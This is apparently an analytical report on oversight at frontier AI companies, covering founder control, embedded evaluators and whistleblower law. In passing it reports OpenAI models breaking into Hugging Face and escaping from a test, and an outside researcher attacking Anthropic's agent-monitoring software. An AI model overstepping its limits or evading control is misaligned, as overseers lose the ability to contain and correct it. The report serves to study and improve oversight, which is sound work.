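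Anthropic's seven co-founders are also a competing source of power. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a single share, held through the co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The founders keep that control until fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would therefore leave the founders with their votes, and he would presumably still influence how they used them.

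The founders' control has an advantage for safety because investors who wanted a faster launch couldn't vote them out. Amodei could side with cautious staff even if that lowered the share price, but the same control would also protect him if he sided against them. The arrangement works well if the founders care more about safety than shareholders do, and badly if they talk each other into a mistake, which is what the trust is meant to guard against. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the rules on who may amend it could matter as much as anything in the safety policy.

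### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, an "appropriate" corporate governance body decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to deploy, and several of Google's internal councils could fill that role. A council could side with DeepMind's safety staff if they opposed a launch, but its members work for Google, and a Google chief executive who wanted the launch could presumably persuade or reassign those members.

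The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above the chief executive. No separate safety trust or nonprofit oversees the board, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused. A large company's board may still restrain an executive for ordinary reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. But if a DeepMind researcher is overruled inside Google, no outside body is responsible for hearing the researcher's concern.

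### Evaluators inside the company

The committee at OpenAI and the trust at Anthropic have the same weakness as the directors of 2022, which is that they learn most of what they know from the company they oversee. One remedy is to put independent evaluators inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how evaluators could work on site with roughly the access of an employee doing the same kind of risk assessment. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants.

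AI companies have tried short outside reviews. In March 2026 one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

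Amodei then said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators, and Altman promised similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four outside organisations for a pilot, including METR, and set out protocols for disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The difference matters because an evaluator who sees only what the company agrees to show is in much the same position as a director at a briefing.

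Even evaluators with full access can't stop a launch, so they need someone to report their concerns to. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company make a senior employee formally accountable for answering the evaluators' findings. If a serious concern remained unresolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. If that failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body. The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter, from which the company could remove sensitive information but not criticism.

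In the Thursday example, the second step would help most. An evaluator who knew about the advisory group's objection could alert Kolter on Tuesday afternoon without asking Altman or risking their career at OpenAI. The committee could then use a power it already has. Quarterly reports are too slow for that, since a concern that arises at a random time would wait an average of six or seven weeks for the next report.

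The last step works only if the government can act on the information. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require evaluators inside the leading developers and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If reports were published quarterly, the public could read about a concern raised at the start of a 60-day wait before the wait ended about two times in three, and nearly always if the wait were 90 days.

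Under that law, someone the chief executive can't dismiss, outvote or persuade to join a rival could block a model he had approved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a start-up can, though Amodei aimed the rules at the leading developers. Officials might also approve whatever the evaluators didn't object to, and the company could then cite that approval as proof that the model was safe. That risk is a reason to let evaluators publish their findings even when the government decides not to act.

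The proposals so far focus on how companies build and use their own AI systems. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover much more, and the decisions of the teams that read flagged chats would be an obvious addition. An on-site evaluator could check a refused referral while there was still time to reconsider it.

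## Do whistleblower protections and resignations change decisions?

An evaluator inside the company can check a refused referral only after learning of it, most likely from the employee whose advice management rejected. That employee can drop the matter, take it further inside the company, go to the authorities or the press, or resign. Workers who report wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, are whistleblowers, and many critics of AI companies think they need far more protection than they have.

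Part of the argument for whistleblower protections is that managers decide more carefully when someone might report them. Suppose a manager can spare the company $200,000 of embarrassment by rejecting a sound referral, but the company would lose $50 million if the refusal came out. If staff are afraid to speak and the chance of exposure is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000, which is less than the refusal saves. If safe channels raise that chance to one in 50, the expected loss is $1 million, which is more than it saves. The protections can change the decision even if nobody blows the whistle. But the same fear could push a manager into approving a referral that deserved a refusal, because a careful refusal can look callous in a newspaper. The threat of disclosure does most good when the report goes to someone who can tell a bad refusal from a sound one.

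### The 2024 dissent at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives helped make the decisions.

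The promise was too vague for the team to enforce. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year, so a team that received 1% in its first year could have been badly short or exactly on schedule. Refusing resources is also harder to challenge than launching a product against advice, because the research slows down without any single decision for a board to review.

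Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI still didn't give his colleagues their chips. It disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing of models under development. Later that month OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee. Leike's criticism may have contributed, but the company had other reasons to strengthen its oversight after the failed dismissal of Altman six months earlier.

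Resigning can also weaken the people who stay. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

The departures drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements. People leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or disclose that promise. If they refused to sign or later broke the promise, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, which was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

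After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back. The company dropped the clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from them. According to AIWI, Anthropic also removed similar terms from its standard agreements. This is the clearest change to come out of the 2024 dissent. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the clauses, whereas giving the Superalignment team its chips would have meant taking them from something else.

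In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the signatories had a legal problem as well as a contractual one, because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking and the dangers the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

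Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' charges thin, and noted that their confidentiality agreements might be the reason. The letter's effect is also unclear. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, three months before the letter, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). The signatories' central idea, that the law should protect warnings about dangers as well as crimes, appears in later legislation, but nobody has shown that lawmakers got it from them. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal rules, but no outcome has become public.

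### The rules since then

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the state's first whistleblower law written for AI developers. The table compares it with the European rules, the main federal proposal and two company policies.

| Rule | Who may report | Concerns that qualify | Who receives the report | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or an anonymous internal channel | Monthly updates on reports made through the internal channel |
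| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within about three months |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | AI employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | Lawbreaking, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | People inside the company or the government | No fixed timetable |
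| OpenAI's policy | Employees, contractors and anyone else working for OpenAI | Misconduct, or a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society | Compliance staff, the Integrity Line or an outside authority | Acknowledgement of misconduct reports in two business days; notice when a safety review ends |
| Anthropic's policy | People working for Anthropic | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; other safety concerns through separate channels | Internal channels, one of them anonymous | No public deadline |

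SB 53 defines danger narrowly. Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The AI model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently doesn't qualify. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one advocate said that she had wanted broad, standard provisions, and that the final text had been "winnowed down".

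Other parts of the law are stronger. Developers can't use contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports, according to the text on FindLaw, so an exit agreement like those from 2024 could no longer block them. The largest developers must tell their directors every quarter what staff have reported and what the company did about it, which would make it harder for a chief executive to keep a warning from the board. If an employee accuses a director, that director doesn't get the update, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

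Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had still not received a vote in August. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the proposal, note that the "substantial and specific" standard has covered federal government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe.

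The EU directive gives whistleblowers the broadest protection for going public. OpenAI summarises it in an appendix to its policy for countries where it has at least 50 employees. The directive may protect a whistleblower who talks to the press if the company or the authorities failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or to evidence being hidden. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people who may receive a report.

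AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer's. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders a detailed critique of the 2024 version, so outside pressure may have helped bring about the changes. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called Anthropic's policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also gives staff an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

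### Would these rules protect a reviewer of violent users?

Suppose an investigator in California recommends telling the police about a user who has described shooting people at a named shopping mall, and a manager refuses.

SB 53 would almost certainly not protect the investigator for reporting that refusal. The investigator might count as a covered employee, for instance if the job included watching for users who want help with biological weapons, but the danger doesn't qualify. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed or injured about 30 other people, well below the threshold of more than 50. Even an attack with 100 victims would fail the second half of the test, because a person would be firing the gun. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police also isn't on the list of recipients for protected reports.

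California's older whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for reports of lawbreaking. Van Dort concluded that OpenAI broke no law in the United States or Canada by staying silent. The investigator could argue that the user's threats were themselves a crime, and a court might accept that, though describing violence to a chatbot often isn't a crime.

If companies had a legal duty to report threats, an employee who exposed a company's silence would be reporting a violation, and ordinary whistleblower law would then apply. Europe may already have a similar duty. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers private chats, refusing to report a suspected threat to life could breach EU law, and OpenAI's European appendix protects good-faith reports of potential breaches even when it is uncertain whether the law applies. The proposed federal act might protect such employees more directly,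 if courts accepted that it covers dangers from a chatbot's user as well as from the chatbot itself.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the investigator, since an "AI Safety Concern" includes a risk to third parties and the potential for misuse. Compliance staff check whether "the right decision makers" made the decision with sufficient information. If so, the review can end without anyone asking whether the decision was correct. The procedure would be more useful if whoever refused had seen only part of the account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, it would matter whether that person knew about the earlier chats on the Edmonton mall. Compliance can also send a concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

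The same policy gives OpenAI staff a surprisingly broad right to report outside the company. They are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without warning OpenAI first, and the listed authorities include law enforcement agencies and any national body that enforces laws. Read literally, that would let an overruled investigator take the case to the police. But the policy also treats improper handling of user data as misconduct, so an investigator who handed over a user's chats could lose their job if that clause prevailed. OpenAI could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence that says which clause takes precedence. This version of the policy dates from January 2026, seven months after staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account.

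### What happens to people who report

The best large-scale evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through hotlines and similar systems run by one provider. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much a company's staff used the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

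A company that gets many reports may therefore be healthier than one that gets few, since few reports can mean that staff don't trust the system. It is less clear that the reports themselves prevented the lawsuits, because managers who welcome bad news may also run better companies in other ways. The effect is also modest, about 93 lawsuits where a company would otherwise have had 100. Most of these reports concerned everyday workplace problems, which a manager can usually check. It is much harder to establish whether a user will attack someone.

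In a 2024 letter, Warren's office asked OpenAI how many reports its Integrity Line hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. The answers would help outsiders judge whether staff trust the hotline, and zero reports would be a bad sign.

Retaliation is a serious risk for people who go further than raising a concern internally. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That figure doesn't apply to everyone who raises a concern, because the sample leaves out people whose managers listened and so had nothing to expose, and because these employees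 were accusing their companies of fraud, not poor judgement. But an investigator thinking of going to the authorities over a manager's head has more in common with them than with a typical hotline user.

Retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI denied that Ryan Beiermeister's firing in January 2026 was related to her reported opposition to erotic content. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove otherwise, and that everyone still at the company will take this uncertainty as a warning. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof towards the employer, but it wouldn't have helped Beiermeister much, because it focuses on catastrophic risks and her reported objection was to erotic content.

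The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties, earns that in about ten minutes. Kokotajlo had about $2 million at stake when he refused to sign, 200 times the maximum fine. Employees can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent, but they have to find a lawyer and may wait years.

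### The 2026 letter and a resignation

Employees who speak together are harder to punish, because a company can quietly get rid of one critic but would struggle to do that to hundreds of its researchers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories, several of whom were anonymous or had left the industry.

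But the 2026 letter was only mild dissent against management. The signatories addressed the government, not their employers, and didn't describe a recommendation that executives had rejected. An executive could agree with all of it, since a rule that slowed every company wouldn't put any one of them behind. By contrast, the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in November 2023 had a single demand, Altman's return, which the board could meet immediately and soon did.

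There was a practical reason to go to the government, since companies that agree among themselves to slow down may face antitrust claims. Four paying subscribers to AI chatbots made that accusation in September, after several chief executives endorsed a slowdown, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

That slowdown is the best evidence that employees' warnings can move executives, but it isn't strong. Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. The essay's title closely echoed the July letter. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed another security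 incident the day after Coxon's announcement, so Amodei might have written the essay anyway. Coxon was also criticising the direction of both companies, so the episode isn't much evidence of how managers treat a specific recommendation.

The resignation had a more traceable effect in Congress, at least briefly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that, according to people familiar with talks among three senators, it was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The leading companies instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee. Employees' warnings that month helped win promises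 from executives, but no new federal law.

### Trade secrets, privacy and timing

The Information reported that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might leak. This concern is reasonable for some product disputes, since a test report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help a rival and endanger the public. The concern is much weaker for a refused referral, where the evidence is mostly what a user typed. In both cases, a confidential report to a public authority exposes far less than a leak to a newspaper.

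The authority that receives a report has to be able to act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. An employee could follow SB 53 and warn the attorney general of a catastrophic danger that no law prohibits, and the attorney general could do little about it. An employee who expects that may well call a journalist instead, which is the outcome the companies say they fear.

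User privacy is a better objection in cases like Tumbler Ridge. If any reviewer who loses an argument may call the police, the most worried reviewer effectively sets the threshold. Suppose a dozen employees discuss an account and decide, correctly, not to refer it. If each has an independent 10% chance of reporting the user anyway, the chance that at least one does is about 72%. At that rate, staff would regularly bypass even an excellent threshold. US law may also be an obstacle. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, its emergency exception depends on what the provider believes, and an employee acting alone might not count as the provider.

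So an overruled reviewer should be able to appeal to someone independent who can read the chats in confidence, such as the outside panel described earlier or a government tipline. The reviewer could then have the right to contact the police directly only if they believed that someone was about to die and that nobody would answer the appeal in time. Reviewers could still make mistakes under this rule, but they would make fewer, and the user's conversations would not reach the press.

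The remaining complaint about whistleblowers is that they usually come forward too late. Warren's office said in 2024 that OpenAI's employees seemed to air safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. The Wall Street Journal's sources described the Tumbler Ridge debate after the shooting. The New York Times reported in late September 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, that the company's executives had dismissed warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

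Late disclosures can still improve the next decision. The end of the exit agreements, for example, helped later employees. For a referral, the speed of the internal channel matters more. Even a slow channel might have been fast enough at Tumbler Ridge. If a rule like SB 53's had existed and covered the case, directors would have received at least two quarterly reports in the eight months between the ban and the attack. A slow channel would be useless if a user wrote that he would attack that night. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering an employee who thinks a user is about to kill someone, although the company aims to acknowledge reports of bribery or expenses fraud within two business days.
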